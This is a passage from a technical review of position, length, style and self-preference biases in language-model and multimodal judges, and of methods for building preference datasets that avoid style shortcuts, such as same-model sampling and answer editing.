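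Position bias also depends on the criterion. In PRIMEAPE, judges favoured the answer in the first slot most when deciding which answer was more relevant, and least when deciding which sounded more natural.

### What causes position bias

Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it can't find a difference in quality but still has to answer. This fits the SAGE results, but it doesn't explain why judges would favour one position over the other.

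In seven of the eight combinations, the slot next to the article won more of the flipped pairs. This was the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when it came last. Earlier research found that language models make best use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt. That would favour the summary farther from the article, because the nearer one was in the middle of the prompt. Perhaps a summary is easier to check against nearby text, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

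Feng and colleagues instead attribute unstable verdicts to judges applying different standards each time they compare two answers. When judges wrote criteria once per question and reused them for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. The improvement is modest, so shifting standards are probably only part of the cause. All of this evidence comes from judges' outputs, and none of these experiments traces the preference to a mechanism inside a model.

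### Multimodal judges

There is much less evidence on multimodal judges than on text judges. An early benchmark, MLLM-Bench, found that 80.3% of GPT-4V's votes stayed the same when the answers were swapped. More recently, *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on all 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench and 1,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80.1% of the first set and 86.3% of the second, and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 88.8% and 92.5%. These flip rates of 7.5% to 19.9% are lower than most of those for text, but that may be because the answers in each pair differ more in quality.

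Random variation explains few of the cases where GPT-4.1 changes its verdict on VL-RewardBench after the responses swap order. When Jwa and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts in each order, the model's consistency rose only from 80.1% to 81.0%. If chance had caused most of the changes, the majority vote should have removed many of them.

They also report a consistency of just 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on VL-RewardBench, but the other 51.0% of pairs are probably not all true flips. If a judge always picks a winner, its accuracy when called once per pair in random order should equal the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the flip rate. For GPT-4.1 this gives 52.9 + 9.95, or about 62.9%, which matches its reported accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gives 58.2%, but the reported accuracy is 47.3%. The most likely explanation is that many of its replies were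 ties or had no readable verdict.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest multimodal study. It introduced MM-JudgeBench, a set of more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages. One part extends VL-RewardBench, and the other consists of questions about charts. The study measured position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the original and reversed orders, and counted unreadable replies as wrong.

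This measure can miss a strong bias. Let q be the share of flipped pairs in which the correct answer was originally in the first slot. If q is the same for always-first and always-second pairs,

accuracy difference = directional bias × (2q - 1)

The judge in the 200-pair example has a directional bias of 15 points, so the accuracy difference is 9 points if q is 0.8 and zero if q is ½. A small difference may therefore mean only that the correct answers were evenly divided between the slots. A large difference is more informative because, apart from the effect of unreadable replies, the flip rate must be at least as large.

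By this measure, the open models varied widely on the VL-RewardBench part. Averaged over languages, the difference was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 36.4 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since the 8B model had a smaller difference than the 32B one. No model exceeded 6.2 points on the chart questions, but we can't conclude that the judges were more stable there without knowing where the correct answers were. Among the more accurate closed models, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest difference, while Grok-4.1-Fast had a very large one.

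The bias was also larger outside English. The average difference rose from 15.8 to 31.2 points for the InternVL-3.5 models, from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma-3, and from 11.0 to 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. Translation should leave the correct answer in the same slot, so this comparison largely avoids the problem with the measure. Developers who label data in several languages should run the swap test in each one.

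Neither multimodal study reports how many flips went to each slot, compares answers from one model with answers from several, or varies the position of the image. If judges favour the answer next to the source material, as they did with articles, moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end could change which answer wins.

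## Testing judges and datasets for style bias

A swap test for position bias works because changing the order of two answers doesn't change their quality. Style bias is harder to test because style and quality tend to change together. A longer answer is often more complete, and a model that formats its answers well may also read images well. If a judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, that could be bias or good judgement. The tester therefore has to vary style while holding quality fixed, or vary quality while holding style fixed.

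### Splitting pairs by length

The cheapest test uses pairs that people have already labelled. Zou and colleagues split them by whether people preferred the longer answer or the shorter one, and measured how often the judge agreed with people in each group:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer - accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that ignores length should do about equally well in both groups. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 human-labelled pairs of answers about images, the difference ranged from 9.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 32.9 for GPT-4o.

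This test can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the people who labelled the pairs. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, measured a 12.9% preference for longer responses among people and a 17.3% preference among AI judges.

Errors in human labels can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and people mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. They will prefer the longer answer in 660 pairs (30 of them wrongly) and the shorter one in 340 (70 of them wrongly). A perfect judge would then agree with people on 95% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 79% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The judge would appear to have a length bias of 16 points, so a small positive result is weak evidence of real bias.

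Pairs that people consider equal give a cleaner test of length bias, since the longer answer should be no better than the shorter one. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when annotators called a tie and judges did not, the judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

When questions have definite answers, judges can be tested against correctness instead of human preference. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs with a long correct solution and a short wrong one, and pairs with the lengths reversed. In its hardest cases, the correct answer is a single line and the wrong one is a detailed chain of reasoning.

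A test for length bias needs pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Laskar and colleagues measured only how often judges preferred a longer wrong answer, so it is hard to tell how much of that preference is due to length. Still, GPT-5-Mini preferred the longer wrong answer more often than any other closed model, although it was the second most accurate of them and had the smallest position bias. Knowing that a judge passes a swap test is evidently little help in predicting how it treats length.

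### Measuring informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues' main measure splits the pairs by informativeness instead of length. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. The measurement has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the question and both answers, without the image, and picks the more informative answer. Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and the prompt tells it to ignore correctness.

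2. The researchers separate the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer from those in which people preferred the less informative one.

3. The judge compares the answers in each pair with the image present. Its informativeness bias is its accuracy when the more informative answer is better minus its accuracy when the less informative answer is better.

The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with accuracies in per cent and biases in percentage points.

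| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer better | Accuracy, less informative answer better | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

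Zou and colleagues summarise the bias as over 30 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and over 50 for the other judges, but LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4 are exceptions. On the second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the bias was 31.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 58.6 for GPT-4o.

Labelling errors could also inflate these figures, but they are unlikely to explain them. All five judges were right less than half the time when the less informative answer was better. Even if these pairs were difficult, an unbiased judge would score about 50%. It would score lower only if most of the labels were wrong, and the researchers had corrected the labelling errors they found by hand.

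The benchmark's overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge could score 68% by always choosing it. With an ordinary prompt, none of the eight judges scored higher than 68%, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.6%. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that the less informative answer was better half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%.

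Zou and colleagues also tested whether informativeness bias is just length bias. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, then kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most five words in length. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell only from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Most of the effect seems to be independent of length. The share is uncertain because padding also makes an answer worse, and the padded answer is usually the less informative one. A judge that penalises repetition would therefore seem more biased towards informativeness than it is.

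### Is GPT-4o a good judge of informativeness?

All these figures depend on GPT-4o's choice of the more informative answer. Zou and colleagues had people make the same choice for 100 pairs from each benchmark. The people agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of pairs from one benchmark and 94% from the other, with Cohen's kappas of 0.82 and 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This shows that GPT-4o applies the criteria much as people do, but the criteria are questionable. Helpfulness and relevance are close to overall quality, and a fluent or confident answer may seem more helpful when the reader can't check it against the image. Some of the measured informativeness bias may therefore be style bias.

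GPT-4o was also one of the judges under test. If its style preferences affect both its informativeness labels and its verdicts, its bias score will be too high. This can't explain the whole result, since LLaVA-1.6-34B scored slightly higher (60.2 points), but it makes the ranking of GPT-4o against Gemini less reliable. Labels from people, or from a model outside the test, would avoid the problem.

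### Rewriting an answer without changing its content

A rewriting test holds quality fixed directly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the condition that an unbiased judge should meet:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is a question with an answer, s is the judge's score, and T is a rewrite that keeps the answer's facts and logic. The average score should stay the same after the rewrite. For a judge that compares answers, the tester can pair each original with its rewrite, show the judge each pair in both orders, and count how often each version wins.

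*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five text-only judges on 50 pairs, each giving the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. The bias score was the share of verdicts favouring the Markdown version minus the share favouring the plain one. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Some preference for clear formatting is legitimate, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. The human sample is small, but the gap between the most biased judges and the human average is wide.

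Soumik tested length bias with two kinds of rewrite. One padded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without improving it, and the other cut an answer short so that it lost content. The results show that a judge can reward completeness without rewarding padding. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one in at least 88% of pairs, but their preference for padding varied much more, from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter version.

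GPT-4o was almost neutral towards padding in this test (-0.04), although Zou and colleagues measured a length bias of 32.9 points for it. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things. Soumik's padding adds only words, while a naturally longer answer usually makes more claims, which GPT-4o seems to favour.

Other multimodal judges do respond to padding. For MM-JudgeBias, Lee and colleagues added filler sentences to 200 answers by hand and had five judges compare each original with its padded version, in both orders. The judges were more vulnerable to padding than to a change of order, and some strongly preferred the padded answers.

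Testers can also vary style and correctness together. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treated the language of the answer as its style, using professional translations of multiple-choice questions. It compared a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language with its accuracy when the languages were swapped. Most of the judges favoured English answers. The same design works for formatting or tone. Because each answer appears in both styles, a difference in accuracy can't come from some questions being harder.

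*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites research ideas in different styles and measures how this changes their scores, their rankings and which ideas make a shortlist. The rankings and shortlists are relevant here because a change in score matters for preference data only if it changes which answer wins.

The main weakness of rewriting tests is that the rewrite may alter the content. For example, removing "probably" makes a sentence sound more confident but also strengthens its claim. People should check a sample of the rewrites against the originals. If an AI model does the rewriting, it should produce both versions, since otherwise the judge may be reacting to that model's wording.

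### Removing the image

A judge that relies on the image should become less accurate without it. Zou and colleagues call this drop in accuracy the image reliance score. It was under 5 points on both benchmarks for all six judges they tested without images. GPT-4o scored 66.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the images and 65.5% without them, and two of the LLaVA judges scored slightly higher without them. Li and colleagues' text-only reward models, described earlier, gave a similar result for trained models.

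As with those models, this shows that the text determines most verdicts, but it doesn't show that the text's style does. The image also had some influence. It helped more when the less informative answer was better, and informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points higher without the image.

A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed verdicts. If adding the image corrects 11% of verdicts and makes another 10% wrong, accuracy rises by only one point although 21% of verdicts have changed. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges labelled figurative and literal sentences with and without a picture of the intended sense. For six judges, fewer than 40% of the labels that changed moved towards that sense. Testers should therefore count the changed verdicts and check whether they changed in the right direction.

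MM-JudgeBias applies the test to judges that score one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. If an answer scores y with all the evidence and ŷ without some of it, the judge's sensitivity is the average of

max(y - ŷ, 0) / (y - 1)

A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1. Answers that scored 1 at the start are left out because their scores can't fall.

Sensitivity averaged 0.29 when Lee and colleagues blacked out only the image, and 0.55 when they also deleted the question. The second condition is more relevant to style, since the judge can assess only the answer. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.99, so it gave almost every answer the lowest score. GPT-5.1 reached only 0.20 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.14, so they kept most of their original scores without seeing the question.

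Some judges may give such scores only because the prompt demands a number. When Lee and colleagues let judges reply that an answer couldn't be assessed, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave that reply in nearly half of the cases with missing evidence. In the cases they still scored, their sensitivity remained low. A judge that labels training data should also be allowed to say that it can't assess an answer.

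### Judges that favour particular models

A judge may also favour the answers of a particular model, including its own. This is hard to measure because that model's answers may simply be better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) address this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* with Philautia-Eval, a method in which every model judges every other.

Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. The same twelve models then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which gave about 1.3 million scores. The researchers averaged these into a 12-by-12 table with a column for each judge and a row for each author, and adjusted it in two steps:

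1. They rescaled each judge's column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that generous and strict judges became comparable.

2. They rescaled each author's row in the same way, which removed the quality of that author's captions as the judges saw it on average.

A positive number in the final table means a judge rates an author's captions more highly than the other judges tend to. All twelve models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without references. With references, the self-preference score was 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.55 for GPT-4o. References lowered the score for some models and raised it for others.

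Favouritism also extended to related models. Among the four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its family, which reuse parts of its training data or components. Using a judge that wrote none of the answers is therefore not enough if it is closely related to a model that did.

These scores measure how unusual a judge's opinion is, not how many labels it would change. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, and InternVL2.5-8B would score close to that even if it overrated its own captions only slightly, as long as the other judges agreed closely with one another.

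Style may not be the only cause, either. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave it a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. A model that misreads an image when writing a caption may misread it the same way when judging. The study also covers only short captions, so the pattern may differ for longer answers.

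### Auditing a dataset

Style can be correlated with the label in a dataset even if the judge passes every test, so the dataset needs a separate audit. The audit requires the answers, the labels and a record of which model wrote each answer. For example, a hypothetical dataset might contain 1,000 pairs, each with one answer from model A and one from model B, with A's answer chosen in 80% of them.

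**Source model.** Comparing each model's share of the chosen answers with its share of all answers shows whether the labels favour one model's answers. If model A wrote half of all the answers but 80% of the chosen ones, a reward model that can recognise A's style can guess the label correctly 80% of the time without using the image.

Even one imperfect clue helps. Suppose A uses headings in 70% of its answers and B in 20%, and that headings have no other connection with winning. Guessing each label from headings alone, as Curci and colleagues do, is then right with probability

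½ + ½ × (0.8 - 0.2) × (0.7 - 0.2) = 0.65

This extends their formula to the case where the stronger model sometimes loses.

The audit also has to establish whether A deserves to win so often. People can compare the answers in 200 random pairs without seeing who wrote them or how they were labelled. If they prefer A in 65% of pairs and the judge preferred it in 80% of the same pairs, the judge probably favours A, because the gap is larger than the human figure's margin of error of about 7 points. If people also prefer A in 80% of pairs, the judge may be fair, but the dataset still rewards A's style.

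**Length.** Count how often the chosen answer is longer, and do this separately for each author. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| | Pairs | A's answer chosen | B's answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| B's answer is longer | 300 | 170 | 130 |

The longer answer wins in 630 + 130 = 760 pairs, or 76%, partly because A writes longer answers and usually wins. If length had no further connection with the label, A would win 80% of the pairs in each row, and the longer answer would win 560 + 60 = 620 pairs, or 62%. The other 14 points must arise either because the judge favours length or because a given author's longer answers tend to be better. A rewriting test on the judge can help decide which.

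A logistic regression, a basic statistical model for predicting one of two outcomes, can test whether style alone predicts which answer was preferred. Its inputs are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, list items, bold text and hedging words, without the image or the question. The test prompts should not appear in the training data, so that repeated photographs don't inflate the accuracy. With 200 test pairs, an accuracy of up to about 57% could be due to chance.

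In the example, an accuracy near 80% could mean that the classifier has learned to recognise model A. To look for other patterns, you can train and test again on a balanced sample of all 200 pairs that B won and a random 200 of the 800 that A won. In this sample, knowing which model wrote each answer no longer helps predict the label, but the longer answer still wins about 72% of the time, so the classifier should still do well. If length mattered only because A writes longer answers, the longer answer would win 50% of the time.

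A larger language model that reads the full text will usually predict the labels better, but its accuracy is harder to interpret because it may detect contradictions or implausible claims as well as style. A classifier given only counts of stylistic features can't detect such errors, so its accuracy is closer to a measure of style. However, it can miss subtler patterns, such as the irrelevant descriptions that mark many rejected answers in POVID, so a low score doesn't prove that the dataset is free of style bias.

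## Generating candidate answers that share a style

The main remedy for style bias in a dataset is to generate both answers in a pair with the same model, prompt, image and settings. The answers still differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. But before a judge labels them, both are equally likely to have any particular habit of wording or formatting. This avoids the problem that can arise with two models, where the stronger model's style predicts the label.

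Generating candidates that share a style removes only the style differences between models. A judge's bias toward certain styles can still affect the labels, and some style features correlate with real errors. For example, a longer description contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. Developers still need a fair judge and a check on length.

### Deconfounded pairs in RLAIF-V

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method for multimodal data and called it a deconfounded strategy. A confounder is a hidden factor that affects two things and so makes them appear linked. Here the confounder is the answer's author, who affects both its style and its quality.

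To reduce false details in answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model that reads images, the researchers had it write several answers to each prompt, changing only the random seed. A larger model checked the claims in each answer, and the answer with fewer false claims became the chosen one.

Counting false claims favours short answers, since they make fewer claims that could be false. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

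Chosen and rejected answers can have the same average length and still differ widely in length within pairs. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) measured an average gap of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) between the two answers in an RLAIF-V pair. The chosen answer was longer in 45% of pairs, by 17 tokens on average, and shorter in 55%, by 14 tokens. The average lengths are therefore nearly equal, since 0.45 × 17 and 0.55 × 14 are both about 7.7. Always picking the shorter answer would still be right 55% of the time, so length is a weak cue to which answer was chosen.

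### Does sharing a style explain the improvement?

Yu and colleagues tested their strategy on prompts from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections described earlier. They used DPO to train LLaVA 1.5 7B on three sets of pairs, then measured how many of its image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Descriptions with an invented object |
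|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 10.1% |
| Human corrections | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 25.7% |
| Human corrections | The models whose answers people corrected | 28.5% |

Replacing the model's own chosen answers with human corrections raised the rate from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. The rate was 54.5% without any of this training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned shallow patterns in the human text instead of the content.

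However, the replacement changed more than style. The human answers were corrected outputs of other models, mainly Muffin and an older version of LLaVA, and none came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin and the older LLaVA also make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5. Across eight types of question, their scores had almost no correlation with its scores (-0.09 and -0.08). Many of the human corrections may therefore have fixed errors that LLaVA 1.5 rarely makes. A cleaner test would replace the chosen answers with equally accurate ones from another model that makes similar mistakes.

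Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that DPO can hardly teach a model an answer that it would almost never write, whatever the answer's style. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward of

β log(π(y) / π_start(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π_start(y) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Suppose training raises the probability of a human correction from e^-200 to e^-160. Its reward is then 0.1 × 40, or 4. If the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the weight of this pair in further training falls from σ(0), or 0.5, to σ(-4), or about 0.02. Learning from the pair almost stops, although the model is still extremely unlikely to write the corrected answer.

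To get around this, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the good answers, some of which GPT-4V had corrected, to make the model more likely to produce them. They then ran DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers with false details on AMBER, a test of image description.

| Training | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
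| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Adding fine-tuning roughly halved the error rate compared with DPO alone, even though the chosen and rejected answers still had different authors, so a difference in authorship doesn't prevent DPO from working well. But the evidence that fine-tuning made DPO more effective is mixed. For the 7B model, the two steps lowered the error rate by 11.5 and 12.1 points separately and by 23.1 points together, so their benefits may just have added up. For the 13B model, the combined reduction of 19.0 points was larger than the sum of the separate ones (14.7), as we would expect if fine-tuning made DPO more effective.

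Another result in RLAIF-V is hard to explain by the probability of the chosen answers alone. Pairs in which a different model, OmniLMM 12B, wrote both answers also reduced false details in LLaVA 1.5 and three other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. OmniLMM's mistakes are similar to LLaVA 1.5's (a correlation of 0.81), which may have helped. Shared style, similar mistakes and the probability of the chosen answers could all have contributed to the original result.

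Improbable answers are a problem only for DPO. A separate reward model scores answers but doesn't write them, so it can learn from answers that no model in the pipeline would produce. The caption experiment described earlier is more relevant to reward models. The reward model there did much better when one model had written both captions in each pair.

### How DT2IT-MRM generates its answers

Zhang and colleagues use same-model sampling to build training data for the DT2IT-MRM reward model. They take prompts with reference answers from 17 existing datasets. Six test visual understanding, such as reading charts, maps and documents. Ten cover science and mathematics, especially geometry, and one covers safety. Most of the questions have short answers that are easy to check, so the collection contains relatively few of the open-ended descriptions in which style varies most.

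The pipeline uses six answering models: GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B) and InternVL3.5 (8B and 38B). For each prompt, it picks one model at random to write all the candidate answers. GPT-5-chat and the smaller Qwen model may format their answers very differently, but both answers in any initial pair come from the same model. The reward model is therefore trained on several styles without learning from these pairs that one model's style usually wins.

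Sampling from one model can produce answers that are too similar to be useful. In SIMA, another dataset method, one answer is the model's most likely output and the other is a random sample. When Wadhawan and colleagues reproduced this method, about 20% of the pairs were exact duplicates. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by sampling at a high temperature. Temperature is a number T that controls how random the choice of each word is:

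P(word i) ∝ exp(z_i / T)

Here z_i is the model's score for word i. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at T = 1, the probabilities become about 0.81 and 0.19 at T = 1.5. Nucleus sampling, which Zhang and colleagues also use, reduces the risk of nonsense by limiting the choice to the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability.

A high temperature may introduce a new cue. If an unlucky choice of words makes an answer both clumsy and wrong, clumsiness will be associated with the rejected label. Penalising clumsiness is partly legitimate, since clear language is one of the judge's criteria, but a reward model could learn to rely on it instead of the image.

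The quality of a dataset depends on more than same-model sampling. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 83,000 pairs from each source, and overall accuracy on three benchmarks was 78.5% with their own data and 73.2% with RLAIF-V. Both datasets take the answers to each prompt from a single model, so most of this gap probably has other causes, such as the choice of prompts and the quality of the labels.

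### When every answer is good or every answer is bad

Answers sampled from the same model often succeed or fail together. If a model misreads a sign in a photograph, it may do so in every sample, and comparing those samples then provides no information about the sign. Yang and colleagues consider this the main weakness of same-model sampling, because shared errors don't affect which answer is preferred.

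Zhang and colleagues address it with a step that they call response diversity enhancement, which depends on the judge's first round of scores:

- If all the answers score low, a proprietary model chosen at random writes a better one with the reference answer in view.
- If all the answers score high, the original model writes worse ones from a copy of the image with added noise.

Under the rule for low scores, winning and losing answers again tend to come from different models. A proprietary model writes the answer that is meant to win, while the losing answers come from whichever model failed the prompt, more often a smaller one. Choosing among several proprietary models prevents any single style from always winning, but it doesn't remove habits that these models share or signs that the answer was written with the solution in view, such as a more confident tone or a shorter chain of reasoning.

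Under the rule for high scores, the same model writes both answers but is given a noisy picture for one of them. It may describe that picture as blurred or hedge its answer, and these phrases would then appear mostly in rejected answers. A reward model could learn to penalise expressions of doubt, including honest ones such as saying that the photograph doesn't show the park's name.

This step added about 50,000 pairs, raising the total from 355,000 to 405,000, and a later filter reduced it to 337,000. Even if every added pair survived the filter, the affected pairs would make up at most about 15% of the single-image data. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many came from each rule.

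A share of 15% can still matter. Suppose that a proprietary model wrote the winning answer in 150 of 1,000 pairs. As in the earlier example, let the winning model use bullet points in 80% of its answers and the losing model in 30%. If the two models write independently, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 84 of these pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in 9. In the other 850 pairs, one model wrote both answers, so they usually share a format. Suppose that only one answer has bullet points in 10% of these pairs, or 85, and that the answer with bullet points wins half the time.

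Guessing the label from bullet points is right only 54% of the time across all 1,000 pairs, but in the 178 pairs where exactly one answer has bullet points, that answer wins 71% of the time. A reward model that could use only bullet points to predict the label would learn a bonus of log(0.71/0.29), about 0.9, for them. One that could also detect the better answers' greater accuracy would learn a smaller bonus. An audit of such a dataset should therefore test the added pairs separately and count how often an answer with a given feature beats one without it.

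The step raised benchmark accuracy slightly, so the extra pairs seem useful overall. That doesn't rule out some style bias, because the benchmarks may reward the same style.

The simplest way to get a better answer without using another source is to show the original model the reference solution and have it write the answer. This keeps most of the model's style, but only the winning answer would then come from a prompt that contains the solution.

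Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, avoid that imbalance by giving the same hint for every answer. Their method, ViPSy, works as follows:

1. The model in training writes several descriptions of the image.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from each description.
3. A judge compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they have in common. It then combines these lists into one hint.
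4. The model writes several answers with both the original image and the hint in its prompt.
5. The judge picks the answers that match the original image best and worst.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model and the same prompt, as in RLAIF-V, but the hint makes it more likely that at least one is right. The hint doesn't appear in the prompt during DPO, so the model has to learn to give the better answer from the image alone.

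After DPO with ViPSy's pairs, LLaVA 1.5 7B mentioned an invented object in 4.0% of its descriptions, compared with 8.6% for RLAIF-V and 31.6% for POVID in the same evaluation. Yang and colleagues' method, which uses corrected answers, also reached 8.6%. The methods differ in their data, judges and training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of sampling. But they suggest that same-model pairs can work very well, and that corrected answers can match them if the model first learns to write those answers.

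### Editing an answer without changing its style

Another way to match style is to make one answer from the other. POVID inserts errors into a good answer, but as described earlier, these edits leave traces that a reward model can recognise without the image. Wadhawan and colleagues try to avoid such traces in VaPR, a dataset of 30,000 pairs whose rejected answers are "hard negatives", wrong answers that closely resemble the right ones.

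VaPR starts from a public collection of images, questions and good answers. It removes unsuitable items, such as multiple-choice questions, and uses keywords to sort the remaining 270,000 or so into ten categories, including colour, counting and spatial relations. GPT-4o then edits a sample of the answers without seeing the images, following instructions that depend on the category. For a counting question, it must change the number, keep it realistic and change as little else as possible. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image."

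If GPT-4o always used the same few replacements, it would create a new shortcut. For example, a reward model could learn that teal is usually wrong if GPT-4o kept changing colours to teal. For colours and numbers, the researchers therefore keep a penalty list of the replacements GPT-4o has used most often. GPT-4o is not allowed to use these again until the list changes, which happens every ten edits. For long captions, GPT-4o first lists the details, such as a green aeroplane or a truck on the left, then changes a random half to three-quarters of them.

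Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria for hard negatives. The table compares VaPR with two other datasets. Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Source of the rejected answer | Average edit distance | Average length gap, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
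| VaPR | GPT-4o edits the chosen answer | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | GPT-4V adds errors to a good answer | 30 | 16 |
| RLAIF-V | The model that wrote the chosen answer | 62 | 15 |

Edit distance, which Wadhawan and colleagues use to judge stylistic difference, is a poor measure of style bias because it doesn't show whether one style is chosen more often. Two RLAIF-V answers may use quite different words, but either could have been the chosen one. In VaPR the differences are small, but the original is always chosen and GPT-4o's edit is always rejected, and a reward model can learn from a tiny difference if it is consistent enough.

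According to the published figures, the rejected answer is longer in 79% of VaPR pairs, by an average of one token, and the chosen answer is longer in the other 21%. The 79% probably includes ties, because the two figures add up to 100% and ties must be common when an edit only changes a word like "four" to "six". If it doesn't, always picking the shorter answer would be right 79% of the time, even though the average difference is only one token.

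The edits may also make an answer less plausible. In one VaPR example, black couches become orange, and in another a white living room becomes turquoise. The penalty list could make this worse by ruling out common colours once GPT-4o has used them often. Weaker editors can also leave contradictions. When the researchers used the open model Qwen3-32B instead, it sometimes changed a bathroom into a kitchen but left the bathtub. They dropped captions and general reasoning questions from that version because the problem was most common in those tasks. Running the text-only test that Li, Wen and colleagues used on POVID would show how much of VaPR's signal comes from such clues.

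DPO training on VaPR raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA 1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the newer models benefited less. With equal numbers of training steps, 10,000 VaPR pairs gave better average results than 17,000 POVID pairs, by 4 to 5% for LLaVA and 2 to 3% for Qwen2-VL. Fine-tuning on VaPR without the preference comparisons lowered most scores, so the gains came from the contrast between answers and not just from extra training on good ones.

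The training curves also suggest that VaPR's pairs are harder to tell apart. With POVID, the model soon gave the chosen answer a higher implicit reward in nearly every pair, while with VaPR the share of such pairs rose more slowly and didn't reach 100%. POVID's pairs could be easier because they contain a shortcut or because their factual errors are more obvious. All of these experiments used DPO, so they don't establish that VaPR would produce a better reward model.

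Editing and same-model sampling suit different purposes. An edited pair isolates one known error, such as a wrong count, and the label is almost certainly correct if the original answer was. But the editor invents that error, and a model might not make it. Same-model pairs contain a model's real mistakes, but someone still has to judge which answer is better.

### Equal style doesn't teach a model to ignore style

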